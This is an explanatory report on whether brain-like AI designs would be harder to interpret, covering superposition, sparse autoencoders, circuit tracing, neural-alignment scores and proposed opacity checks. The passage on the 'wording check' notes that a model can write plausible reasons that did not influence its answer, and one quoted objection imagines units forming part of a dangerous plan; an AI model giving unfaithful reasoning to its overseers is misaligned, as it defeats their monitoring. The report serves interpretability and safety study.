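# Would Brain-Like AI Be Harder to Understand, and Should It Be Avoided?

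## The question and the terms it needs

Brain-like AI is artificial intelligence whose design copies one or more named features of the brain, such as its feedback loops, electrical pulses, lifelong learning or sparse wiring. Some researchers pursue it because the brain is the one system that everybody agrees is intelligent, and others because brains run on very little power. People who work on AI safety worry that because scientists understand the brain poorly, they may also poorly understand any machine that resembles it. If that is right, the brain could be a bad model for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can.

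The simplest version of the worry appears on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety. An entry there on AI copied mostly from the human brain points out that the makers of such AI need to understand its inner workings only well enough to simulate them. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, made a similar point in 2014 in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. He wrote that working out the answers in an exam is likely to take more understanding than copying a classmate's. A team that copied the brain could succeed without knowing why its system worked, whereas a team that derived intelligence from mathematical principles would probably have to know.

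This argument contains two claims, and one can be true without the other. The first is that copying lets builders skip the understanding. The second is that what they copied would stay hard to understand afterwards. The exam comparison supports only the first, because a student who has copied a correct answer can still study it. A running program is also much easier to study than a living brain, but whether studying it would succeed depends on what the builders copied.

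### Neural networks and neurons

An artificial neural network consists of units, each of which does a small piece of arithmetic. A unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here the $x$'s are the incoming numbers, the $w$'s are the weights, $b$ is a constant and $f$ is a function that might simply replace negative values with zero. The result, $a$, is the unit's activation. Designers stack units in layers, so the activations of one layer become the inputs of the next. *Brain-inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review of the field, likens the weights to synapses, the junctions between biological neurons.

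Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training usually starts from random values. The developers run the network on examples, measure its error $L$, and nudge every weight in the direction that makes the error smaller:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The step size $\eta$ is small, and training repeats the step many times. A procedure called backpropagation computes all the slopes $\partial L/\partial w$ in one backward sweep through the layers. After training, developers usually freeze the weights, so only the activations then change from one input to the next. Trained networks are hard to understand partly because programmers write the training procedure but don't choose the weights it produces. A developer can print out every weight and still not know what a weight of 0.37 between two particular units is for.

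The transformer is the kind of network used in nearly all large language models (LLMs), the systems that produce text in chatbots. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention calculates how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion. It does this for every token. A small ordinary network then processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the transformer produces a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the stack again. Within a run, information moves only from the first layer towards the last.

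The artificial unit descends from a 1943 model by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who treated the neuron as a logic device that either turns on or doesn't, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) recounts. Real neurons do send all-or-nothing pulses, called spikes, when their inputs push the voltage across the cell's membrane past a threshold. But at most synapses a spike releases chemicals that raise or lower the voltage of the next cell, and other chemicals, such as dopamine, spread more widely and change how whole groups of cells respond. *Making AI 'Smart'* (2021) points out that a synapse is far more complex than a number in a matrix. Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence Is Nothing Like a Brain — or a Mind* (2025) repeats a remark that IBM researcher Leo Kozachkov made to Quanta, that artificial networks are "huge simplifications".

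According to Nautilus' *Why AI lags behind the human brain in computational power*, researchers who tried to reproduce the behaviour of single pyramidal neurons, a common cell type in the cortex, needed an artificial network with seven layers of 128 units each. The cells combined their inputs over tens of milliseconds, and their dendrites, the branching fibres that receive the inputs, seemed to do significant processing of their own, which depended on where and when each input arrived. Nautilus suggests thinking of many neurons as deep networks in themselves. That goes somewhat beyond the result, which measures how large a network is needed to imitate a cell and does not show that the cell contains anything like layers. Still, researchers would have far more to explain in a design that copied neurons in this much detail than in one that copied only the pattern of connections between simple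 units.

### What makes a system opaque

Opacity is how hard it is for people to find out what a system is computing and why it acts as it does. One cause is secrecy. A company may refuse to show outsiders its model, and disclosure would fix this. A second cause is lack of expertise. A loan applicant who received the full code of the system that rejected her probably couldn't understand it, though a specialist might. The third cause is complexity so great that specialists with access to every weight and activation still cannot explain what the system did. Interpretability, the research that tries to explain a trained system from its internal workings, exists because of this third problem.

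Whether brain-like designs are harder to understand depends only on how complex they are to someone with full access to them. Secrecy is a separate issue, because a firm can keep a very simple system secret or publish a baffling one, whether or not the design is brain-like.

The same distinction weakens the opening argument, since the brain seems mysterious partly because researchers have poor access to it. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have perfect access to every computation in an artificial network, while brains are noisy and allow only limited access. A brain-like program on an ordinary computer would not have that problem, but it might well be hard to understand for another reason. The same paper reports that models built from simple, mathematically readable features, such as the edge-detecting filters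 used to describe the first visual area of the macaque cortex, consistently fell short at predicting large-scale neural activity. It attributes this to populations of neurons being very mixed and inherently hard to interpret. The opening argument therefore keeps some force, though less than the brain's general mysteriousness would suggest.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on AGI built on the brain's principles of learning and cognition, thinks the comparison is beside the point. Such a system would build up a learned world-model, an unlabelled store of knowledge and expectations drawn from experience. Some people expect this store to be easier to read than the inside of an LLM. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* Byrnes calls that question a red herring, true or false, because the same obstacles would remain:

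- Some entries may resist description altogether, like the unspoken tricks of a charismatic salesperson.
- Careful scrutiny of one entry does not help much when there are millions.
- The system would keep learning, so any analysis would go out of date.
- A firm that kept pausing its system to check it could lose to a firm that didn't.

This argument is a strong reply to anyone who expects interpretability alone to make a brain-like system safe, but a weaker reason to drop the comparison. Someone choosing between two designs needs to know which one makes these obstacles worse, and constant learning, at least, is much less of a problem in a model whose weights stay frozen.

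### Four meanings of "brain-like"

Feather and colleagues complain that their field has never agreed on when a model counts as brain-like. They list several ways the term is used, based on resemblance in structure, built-in assumptions, training, or principles of computation such as the efficient use of energy. For judging how hard a design would be to understand, it is more useful to separate four things it might share with the brain: its internal representations, its architecture, its way of learning and its hardware.

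Representations are the patterns of internal activity that stand for things in the world. To compare them, researchers show the same pictures to an animal and to a network, record the activity in both, and ask how well one predicts the other. The difficulty is knowing how good a match is good enough. Feather and colleagues propose using the differences between individual brains as the yardstick. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be any chosen measure of the distance between two sets of recordings, $X_i$ and $X_j$ the recordings from two animals, and $X_m$ those from the model. The test compares

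$$\{\mathcal{M}(X_i, X_j)\} \quad \text{with} \quad \{\mathcal{M}(X_m, X_i)\}$$

and the model passes if a statistical test cannot tell the two sets of distances apart and the model's distances are not systematically larger. In other words, the model has to be no further from a brain than one brain is from another. By the paper's account, models come close on some standard recordings from visual cortex and still fall short on hearing and language. A pass would be a fact about activity, and would leave open how the system was built.

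Architecture covers the parts and how they connect, including feedback loops, specialised modules and units that spike. *Embedded FPGA Acceleration of Brain-Like Neural Networks* (2025) uses "brain-like" only for models that meet tighter biological constraints than mainstream networks do. Its networks consist of populations of units, which represent areas of the cortex, and projections, which represent the fibre bundles between those areas.

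The learning process is also a separate matter. Backpropagation carries an error signal back through the entire network, whereas a synapse seems to change mostly according to what is happening nearby. *Unsupervised representation learning with Hebbian synaptic and structural plasticity* (2024) uses local rules of this kind, in which a connection changes according to the joint activity of the two units it links. Its networks are still feedforward, meaning that activity runs through them in one direction, without the loops found in the brain.

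Engineers usually use "neuromorphic" to describe hardware. *When Brain-inspired AI Meets AGI* (2023) gives as examples IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi, chips that process information with spiking networks. A network running on such a chip need not be large or hard to understand.

Some definitions of brain-like AI also specify how interpretable it is. *Rethinking Intelligence* (2026) defines a "Brain-like Neuron Network" by four properties: an architecture that nobody designed by hand, structural assumptions similar to the brain's, the ability to go on evolving by itself, and high interpretability. This contradicts the usual assumption that brain-like AI is opaque, but defining these networks as interpretable doesn't show that brain-like systems are. Interpretability here also refers to how the structure develops and how data move through it. An engineer could understand both and still be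 unable to explain why the system chose one action over another.

The transformer shows how far the four meanings can diverge. It runs on ordinary digital chips. It learns by backpropagation, typically from far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, and then its weights stop changing. Its architecture has weighted connections and layers, as the brain does, but no spikes and no loops within a single run. In all three respects it is a poor likeness of the brain. Yet *When Brain-inspired AI Meets AGI* describes one study that found high similarity between biological networks and graphs of the connections in vision transformers, and another that linked the internal dimensions of Wav2Vec 2.0, a speech model, with neurons in the human brain. These findings depend heavily on the measure of similarity, and the shortfall on language that Feather and colleagues report is a reason not to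 rely on them much. Still, they are enough to show that a system's representations can come to resemble the brain's while its designers copy very little biology.

Spiking networks, by contrast, are more biologically plausible than typical networks, but according to Feather and colleagues they are often worse at predicting neural responses or behaviour. Making a network more like the brain in one sense can therefore make it less like the brain in another, so the claim that opacity rises with likeness to the brain is unclear unless the kind of likeness is specified.

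### Three routes to general intelligence

The safety literature classifies designs differently, by how their builders would reach AGI. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) distinguishes three routes. In de novo AI, programmers devise the algorithms from scratch. In neuromorphic AI, researchers study the brain and adopt certain key features of its architecture without copying any one person's brain. "Neuromorphic" here describes the design, so such a system could run on ordinary chips. Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular person's brain, translating the scan into a model and running the model on a computer. A simulation of a generic human brain would fall somewhere between neuromorphic AI and whole brain emulation.

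In The Conversation, Bostrom described emulation as a process in which technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and pass the slices under microscopes. Software would extract the map of connections, which the builders would combine with models of how each type of neuron behaves. He thought this would take very sophisticated technology but no deep new theory. Builders taking the neuromorphic route have to decide which features of the brain to keep, so Eth expects it to demand more conceptual understanding than emulation, which demands more knowledge of detail. That counts somewhat against the simplest version of the worry, because people who pick out working principles from the brain must know at least something about what those principles do. Bostrom nevertheless ranked the neuromorphic route as the least safe of the three, partly for reasons to do with values rather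 than opacity.

Today's large models don't fit neatly into this scheme. Eth's definition groups a transformer with AI designed from scratch. But Bostrom liked avoiding biology because working from mathematical first principles would force builders to understand their system, and nobody derived a transformer's weights that way. Training a very large network looks closer to the paths that rely on brute computing power, which Bostrom discussed separately. He objected to those paths for the same reason he objected to neuromorphic AI, that they could succeed without full understanding. The realistic alternative to a brain-like design is therefore another system that people would have to study after building it, so a brain-like design could be hard to understand without being harder than the alternative.

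"Hard to understand" means little without tests, so anyone judging a proposed design has to start with measurement. Five checks (access, size, wording, durability and prediction) can supply the tests. The next question is whether AI systems are converging on the brain. If they are not, the worry applies only to designs that set out to copy it. The brain-like features then need examining one at a time, because feedback loops might make a system harder to understand while sparse wiring makes it easier. The last question is whether the brain is a good target at all, which depends on what copying it might add in capability or safety, and on whether other routes to general intelligence are any easier to understand.

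## How to tell how hard a system is to understand

Explaining a system normally means giving a description of it that is shorter than the system itself. In his September 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that some of what the brain does may have no such description. He started from a theorem by McCulloch and Pitts, who had proved that a finite network of their artificial neurons can carry out any behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. The converse is also true, so networks and descriptions are equivalent in principle, but this doesn't establish which is shorter.

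For simple tasks, describing what a system does is simpler than describing its mechanism. Von Neumann considered the task of recognising triangles. A triangle with straight sides is easy to define, but people also recognise triangles with curved sides, with gaps in the outline, or with only some shading to mark the inside, and each addition makes the definition longer. Recognising triangles is a tiny part of the general ability to see that one thing looks like another, which he called visual analogy. He saw no basis for saying whether defining that ability would take thousands of volumes or millions. He thought the connection pattern of the visual brain might already be its simplest definition.

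Later mathematics lets us state von Neumann's conjecture more exactly. Let $K(f)$ be the length of the shortest description from which a machine could reproduce a function $f$, and let $|W|$ be the length of a complete list of the connections in a network that computes it. A useful explanation needs $K(f)$ to be much smaller than $|W|$, and von Neumann conjectured that for visual analogy the two are about equal. Failing to find a short description can't confirm this, because no general procedure can compute $K(f)$. Von Neumann was also tentative about the conjecture, and still believed that people would need a new logical theory to understand very complicated automata. The conjecture is also a weaker argument against brain-like AI than it first seems, because $K(f)$ depends on the task and not on the machine. If visual analogy has no short definition, a transformer that masters it is no easier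 to summarise than a brain.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) are more hopeful in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, because they separate how a network learns from what it has learned. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The code specifies the architecture, the objective (the error that training reduces) and the learning rule. Students can understand all of this code, unlike the millions of weights that training produces.

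Lillicrap and Kording use two games to explain the difference. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a short list of rules for Go, and any small set leaves out others that would greatly improve a player's game. They expect a generally intelligent system to be more like Go, because most of what it knows is a mass of separate facts about a complicated world. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and neither fact follows from a general principle. Consistent with this, they cite findings that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that even the compressed versions made no sense to a human reader.

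They conclude that neuroscientists should concentrate on how the brain develops and learns. But the builders of a brain-like AI could understand its learning rules completely and still not know what it had learned or why it had just done something. The builders of large language models are already in that position. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe it using three levels of explanation proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. For an LLM, engineers know the chips, the code and the training objective but not the procedure, and they can't predict many of the model's abilities from what they do know.

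Trained networks are sometimes simpler than they look, though. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a simulated network of 5,000 neurons whose activity always stays within six dimensions, so six numbers summarise its state at any moment. An analyst can recover those dimensions just by recording the network's spontaneous activity. This was an easy case, since the network was linear and its wiring forced the simplicity. A less artificial example is "grokking", in which a network appears only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts to handle new ones. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), measures of the network's internal complexity typically fall when this happens. Researchers therefore need to measure how far a design can be compressed. Even Lillicrap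 and Kording allow that modularity or noise might make real brains easier to understand than artificial networks.

### Why single units are hard to read

The obvious way to study a trained network is to find out which inputs activate each unit. Researchers who did this kept finding units, which they call polysemantic, that responded to apparently unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars in one image model. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used small artificial networks to demonstrate a possible cause, which they called superposition. A network in superposition represents more features (properties of the input or of the system's own reasoning) than it has units, so each unit has to take part in representing several.

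The standard illustration stores five features in two units. Plot the activation of one unit along the horizontal axis and of the other along the vertical axis, and give each feature a direction $v_i$ pointing to one corner of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart. If $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, the two units hold the sum

$$h = x_1v_1 + x_2v_2 + x_3v_3 + x_4v_4 + x_5v_5$$

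To recover a feature, the next layer measures how far $h$ points in that feature's direction and subtracts a constant:

$$\hat{x}_i = \max(0,\; v_i \cdot h - 0.31)$$

Subtracting the constant cancels the overlap between neighbouring directions, which is $\cos 72^\circ \approx 0.31$. Suppose that only feature 1 is active, at full strength. Before the subtraction, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Afterwards only feature 1 is left, at 0.69, and a larger weight can scale it back to 1. The scheme works in this case, and the network has stored five features in two dimensions.

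Now suppose features 1 and 3 are active together. The readings before subtraction are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5, and afterwards only feature 2's reading is above zero. The next layer gets a signal for a feature that is absent and none for the two that are present. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the same kind of error, with "dog" and "heart" coming out as "apple". Superposition is therefore worthwhile only if features are rarely active at the same time. If each of the five is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about one input in a thousand. That rises to 81% of inputs if each is active half the time.

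A polysemantic unit is not proof of superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways for one to arise. In the simplest, a network has two units and only two features, but the features point along the diagonals when the units' activities are plotted on two axes. Both units then respond to both features, even though there are enough units for each feature to have its own.

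Neurons in the cortex respond to mixtures as well, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues reported that many cells in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing a memory task responded to particular combinations of what the animal had seen and which task it was performing. They argued that this mixing was useful. Suppose a later neuron should fire when exactly one of two conditions, $a$ and $b$, holds (each is 1 if it holds and 0 if not). No weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ gives the right answer in all four cases. But if another cell responds only when both conditions hold, its output is $ab$, and the sum $a + b - 2ab$ is right in every case. In this example the mixing performs part of the computation, whereas superposition compensates for having too few units. Giving a network more units could therefore reduce superposition without removing this kind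 of mixing.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) try to explain both the biological and artificial cases with one theory in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*. Both brains and ordinary networks have mixed responses, so for now these responses don't distinguish brain-like designs from others.

### Tools for separating features

If a network does store its features in superposition, researchers have to pull them apart before they can study them. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. They use it as follows:

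1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record the list of activations, $h$, that one layer produces for each token.
2. Train the autoencoder to turn $h$ into a much longer list, $z$, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then to rebuild $h$ from $z$.
3. For each entry in $z$, collect the passages that make it largest and give it a label that fits them.
4. Raise or lower that entry, feed the altered activations back into the model, and see whether its output changes as the label would suggest.

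In the second step, training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt version. The first term penalises bad copies and the second penalises the use of many entries at once. Researchers choose $\lambda$, and also the length of $z$, so the features they find depend partly on their own settings.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer and split 512 units into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew. A rater who didn't know which were features and which were units found the features much easier to interpret. Anthropic later used the fourth step on a full-sized Claude model. When its researchers boosted a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in answers where it was irrelevant.

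The method has since lost some of its reputation. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a survey from September 2026, reports that different teams got different maps of the same model and that many features were vaguer than their labels. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no evident connection to God. For practical jobs such as detecting lies, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford commentary on the field's quarrels, mentions a similar result from AxBench, a test on which sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines.

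Even a good list of features doesn't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025 and explained in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, is meant to show this by finding circuits, which are sets of units and connections that together produce a given behaviour. Researchers first build a substitute for the small ordinary network in each layer, using sparse features and training it to give nearly the same output. They run one prompt and note which features become active. Next they calculate how much each active feature contributed to every later one and to the output, and they delete the weak links to get a diagram that a person can read. Finally, they alter some of the features in the original model to test the diagram.

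TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude to complete a rhyme. The first line ended in "grab it" and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for words that rhyme with "grab it" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

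A trace like this is good evidence about one response to one prompt, but it doesn't establish that the model handles all rhymes the same way. The substitute is only an approximation, so the diagram omits part of the computation. Because the method takes the attention pattern as given, it also doesn't explain why the model drew on some earlier words rather than others.

### Cammarata's challenge

Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that the superposition account was mostly a mistake. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, and co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car unit famous. He now thinks that unit detects V shapes. It also responds to fox faces and pool tables, but not to dobermann faces or snail shells. If he is right, researchers can study a network's own units without untangling them first.

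His best evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image model that contained the unit. In the original model, almost none of the last layer's units made sense. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary architectural improvements that later designers had introduced for other reasons. He reports that 99 to 100% of the last layer's units became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. On the superposition account, a smaller network should pack unrelated things together, but he found that its units covered broader categories instead. For example, one unit for cars replaced several units for particular kinds of car.

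He proposes "recursive generalization" instead of superposition, in which a unit comes to respond to more, related patterns during training. One unit in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final unit would probably call it an arbitrary mixture.

His figures for language models are preliminary. In the open-weights model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. (A pole seems to be one direction, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation.) He warns that these numbers depend on the threshold for counting weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

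People have compared the 90% with a much lower figure from 2023, when a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the two numbers are not directly comparable, because the models, the tools and the standard of success all differ. The Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL and found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so the main uncertainty is over what counts as a single meaning.

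Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* quotes him as calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" and says several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. The technical companion paper had not yet appeared. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* is much more enthusiastic but acknowledges that Cammarata could be right about his finding and wrong about what it means.

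Nanda also objects, Hindustan Times reports, that knowing what each unit responds to doesn't tell you what the units do in combination. A harmless-looking unit for pointed objects could be part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with another unit. This objection would apply even if every figure held up. Identifying what every unit does also gets harder as more units are involved. If each unit in a ten-unit circuit has an independent 90% chance of having a known job, all ten will have known jobs only about 35% of the time.

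The InceptionV1 result matters more for choosing between designs than the 90% figure does. If other groups reproduce it, that would show that one network can be far easier to understand than another of the same size, trained on the same data, because of details that engineers adopted for unrelated reasons. Likeness to the brain might then be a worse guide to how hard a network is to understand than those details are.

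### Five checks

Interpretability researchers have no agreed measure of opacity. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning it has many intriguing results but little consensus on the basic concepts. The five checks below draw on tests that researchers already use, but the arrangement is original to this report and not an established standard for comparing designs. They work best on systems of similar ability, since a weak system is usually easier to explain whatever its design.

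The access check tests whether investigators can read, copy and replay every internal value. Engineers can measure the share of values they can record while the system runs, then restore a saved state and see whether the same input gives the same output. A network on an ordinary computer does extremely well on this check, and researchers can also silence or stimulate any of its units, as *Towards Monosemanticity* notes. A good result makes an explanation possible but doesn't guarantee one. The same network might pass on a standard chip and fail on one whose internal values nobody can read.

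For size, the question is how many parts it takes to explain a behaviour without losing performance. Researchers choose a behaviour, propose a set of parts $C$ that might produce it, hold everything else at its average activation, and test what is left. The size is the smallest set that still does the job:

$$\text{size} = \min |C| \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{performance}(C) \geq 0.95 \times \text{performance}(\text{whole system})$$

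The 95% threshold could be set differently, but it has to be the same for both designs. Researchers have used this kind of comparison on weight-sparse transformers, in which training forces most of the weights to zero. Nobody can try every possible set of parts, so the measured size is only an upper limit on the smallest one. The count also depends on what you count as a part. The simulated network with 5,000 neurons looks large if you count neurons and tiny if you count dimensions. Sparse autoencoders create the opposite risk of making a system look too simple. A diagram with ten features looks simple even if each feature has a vague label and stands for activity spread over thousands of units.

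Some systems do much of their reasoning in text that people can read, and the wording check measures how much. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so any chain with more steps than layers has to pass through the tokens it writes. Models trained to reason do this heavily by writing a chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. One measure is the longest series of internal steps a system can take without writing anything. Another is whether the answer changes to match when a sentence in the middle of the reasoning is changed. The second measure is necessary because a model can write plausible reasons that had no influence on its answer. A model can also do much between one word and the next that doesn't appear in its text. In the rhyming example, nothing Claude wrote showed that candidate rhymes were already active.

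Durability is how long an explanation stays true. Byrnes expects it to be a problem in any system that keeps learning. To measure it, investigators write down what their explanation predicts, let the system run and learn, and repeat the same tests at intervals until the predictions begin to fail. An explanation of a model with frozen weights should hold until the developers release an update. Even with the same weights, though, the model may behave differently after a long conversation or when it has access to saved notes, so the tests have to include those conditions. Vague explanations last longer than precise ones because they rule out less. For example, "the system tries to be helpful" might stay true however much the system learns.

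The last check, prediction, tests whether people can use an explanation to forecast what an intervention will do. Investigators record their forecast, silence or boost the part, and compare the result with the forecast. They should also make a change of the same size to a randomly chosen part, and see whether a much simpler method could have forecast the result equally well. This check comes closest to what a safety assessor needs, which is to know what a system will do in a new situation. However, a successful intervention can still make an explanation look better than it is. Boosting a feature far beyond its normal range may produce effects that never occur in ordinary use. A part can also be necessary for a behaviour without explaining it. In a well-known study of a microprocessor, removing single transistors stopped particular video games from running but didn't reveal how the chip worked.

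Interventions that have no effect can mislead too, for a reason von Neumann gave in his 1948 lecture. Engineers design computers to make any fault conspicuous, and they locate it by dividing the machine into smaller and smaller sections, which works well only when there is a single fault. Organisms keep running when components fail and make the effects as inconspicuous as possible. If a brain-like design tolerated faults in the same way, silencing an important part might change nothing, because other parts would compensate. Investigators would then have to silence parts in combination, and a system with just 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

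## Whether AI systems are becoming more like brains

If AI systems were becoming more like brains without developers intending it, the worry about brain-like AI would apply to nearly every developer. Most of the evidence concerns representations, because researchers have a standard way to score how closely those match the brain's. Whether architectures and learning methods are also becoming more brain-like is a separate question.

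### How researchers score likeness to a brain

Neural alignment measures how well a model's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, used a typical version of the test:

1. Take recordings of monkeys' responses to 2,560 pictures, from 88 electrodes in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, and 168 in the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a late stage that helps to recognise objects.
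2. Run the model on the same pictures and note the activations, $h$, of one layer.
3. Using 90% of the pictures, fit a linear map that turns the activations into predicted responses, $\hat{y} = Mh + c$.
4. Predict the responses to the other 10%, and calculate the correlation $r$ between the predictions and the real recordings, $y$. Repeat this ten times.
5. Divide by the highest correlation that any model could achieve:

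$$\text{alignment} = \frac{r(\hat{y}, y)}{r_{\max}}$$

The maximum correlation, called the noise ceiling, is below 1 because a neuron responds a little differently each time the animal sees the same picture, and no model can predict the random part. If a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with the recordings and the ceiling is 0.8, the score is 0.4 divided by 0.8, or 0.5.

A high score shows that the model's activations contain enough information to predict the brain's. A model can score highly even if it has features the brain lacks, because the linear map uses whichever activations help and ignores the rest. Suppose a brain area represents shape and colour, and a model represents shape, colour and watermarks. The model could score perfectly even though nothing in the brain area corresponds to its watermark detectors.

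Kohitij Kar's team looked for this problem by reversing the test and checking how well neurons predicted the models' units, according to UA.News' *Researchers find a discrepancy between AI and brain mechanisms*. The team used 1,320 images of ten familiar objects and 300 more in styles such as outlines and drawings. The models predicted the neurons well, but many of the models' units were much harder to predict from the neurons. The team found no such gap when comparing one brain with another. The parts of the models that matched the brain also predicted human behaviour better than the other parts did.

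Gokce and Schrimpf found that some convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, already had high neural alignment before any training. A high alignment score therefore does not show that training made a network brain-like.

The brain-like parts of a model may not be the parts that solve the task. ETV Bharat's *AI 'Brain' May Look Like Our Own* (2026) reports a study of 17 language models, with 3 to 72 billion weights, on pattern-completion puzzles such as AAABAAA. The researchers recorded people's brain waves on the same puzzles and looked for the attention heads (the components that decide which tokens to draw on) that matched them best. Removing those heads did little damage, but removing the 12.5% of heads that ranked highest for carrying the task itself lowered accuracy by as much as 42.6 percentage points more than removing heads at random. Some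 of the brain-like heads picked out the odd item in the sequence, much as people's eyes did. The researchers concluded that similarity to brain activity mostly reflects how a model takes in the puzzle, not how it works out the answer.

Neuroscientists also disagree about whether a model that predicts brain activity explains it. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports a debate between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault, as several teams spend tens of millions of dollars on large networks trained on brain recordings. Such a network could easily be as hard to understand as the tissue it predicts, but it doesn't have to be. Benjamin Cowley and colleagues trained large models to predict neurons in macaque V4, and these did more than 30% better than competing models, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (2026). The researchers then compressed the models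 to about a thousandth of their size and could work out what individual units did, including a group that responded to dots. V4 is only one visual area, so this is weak evidence about general intelligence, but it shows that a model can match the brain closely and still do well on the size check.

### Alignment does not keep rising with capability

Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 vision models from scratch, so that they could vary architecture, size and the number of training images separately. They then fitted curves to the results, where $C$ is the computation used in training, in units of $10^{13}$ arithmetic operations:

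$$S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06} \qquad S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}$$

The behavioural score measures whether a model confuses the same objects that primates do. It approaches 1 on this curve, but halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much computation. The neural score levels off at 0.48. Models with convolution or recurrence (feeding a network's state back into itself) started ahead, but the others caught up as the training data grew. Training without labels didn't raise the plateau either.

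Gokce and Schrimpf acknowledge that the exact curves may not hold for much larger models. A score of 0.48 is also better than it sounds, because even another monkey's brain probably wouldn't score 1. Still, these models' mistakes became more primate-like without their internal activity becoming correspondingly more primate-like, so judging the models only by their behaviour would overestimate the resemblance.

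*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compares how accurately models classify ImageNet photographs with how well they match IT neurons on Brain-Score, a public leaderboard for models of the brain. The best match improved with accuracy until models classified about 70% of the photographs correctly and explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Above 70%, more accurate models matched the neurons less well.

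They saw the same reversal when they tested hundreds of publicly available models on another set of recordings. Of these, 111 were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

To find out why, Linsley and colleagues had people mark the parts of each picture that helped them recognise the object, and compared these with the pixels that influenced the models. The model that matched people best accounted for about half of the variation in the human maps. More accurate models matched the human maps less closely and relied more on features such as background textures.

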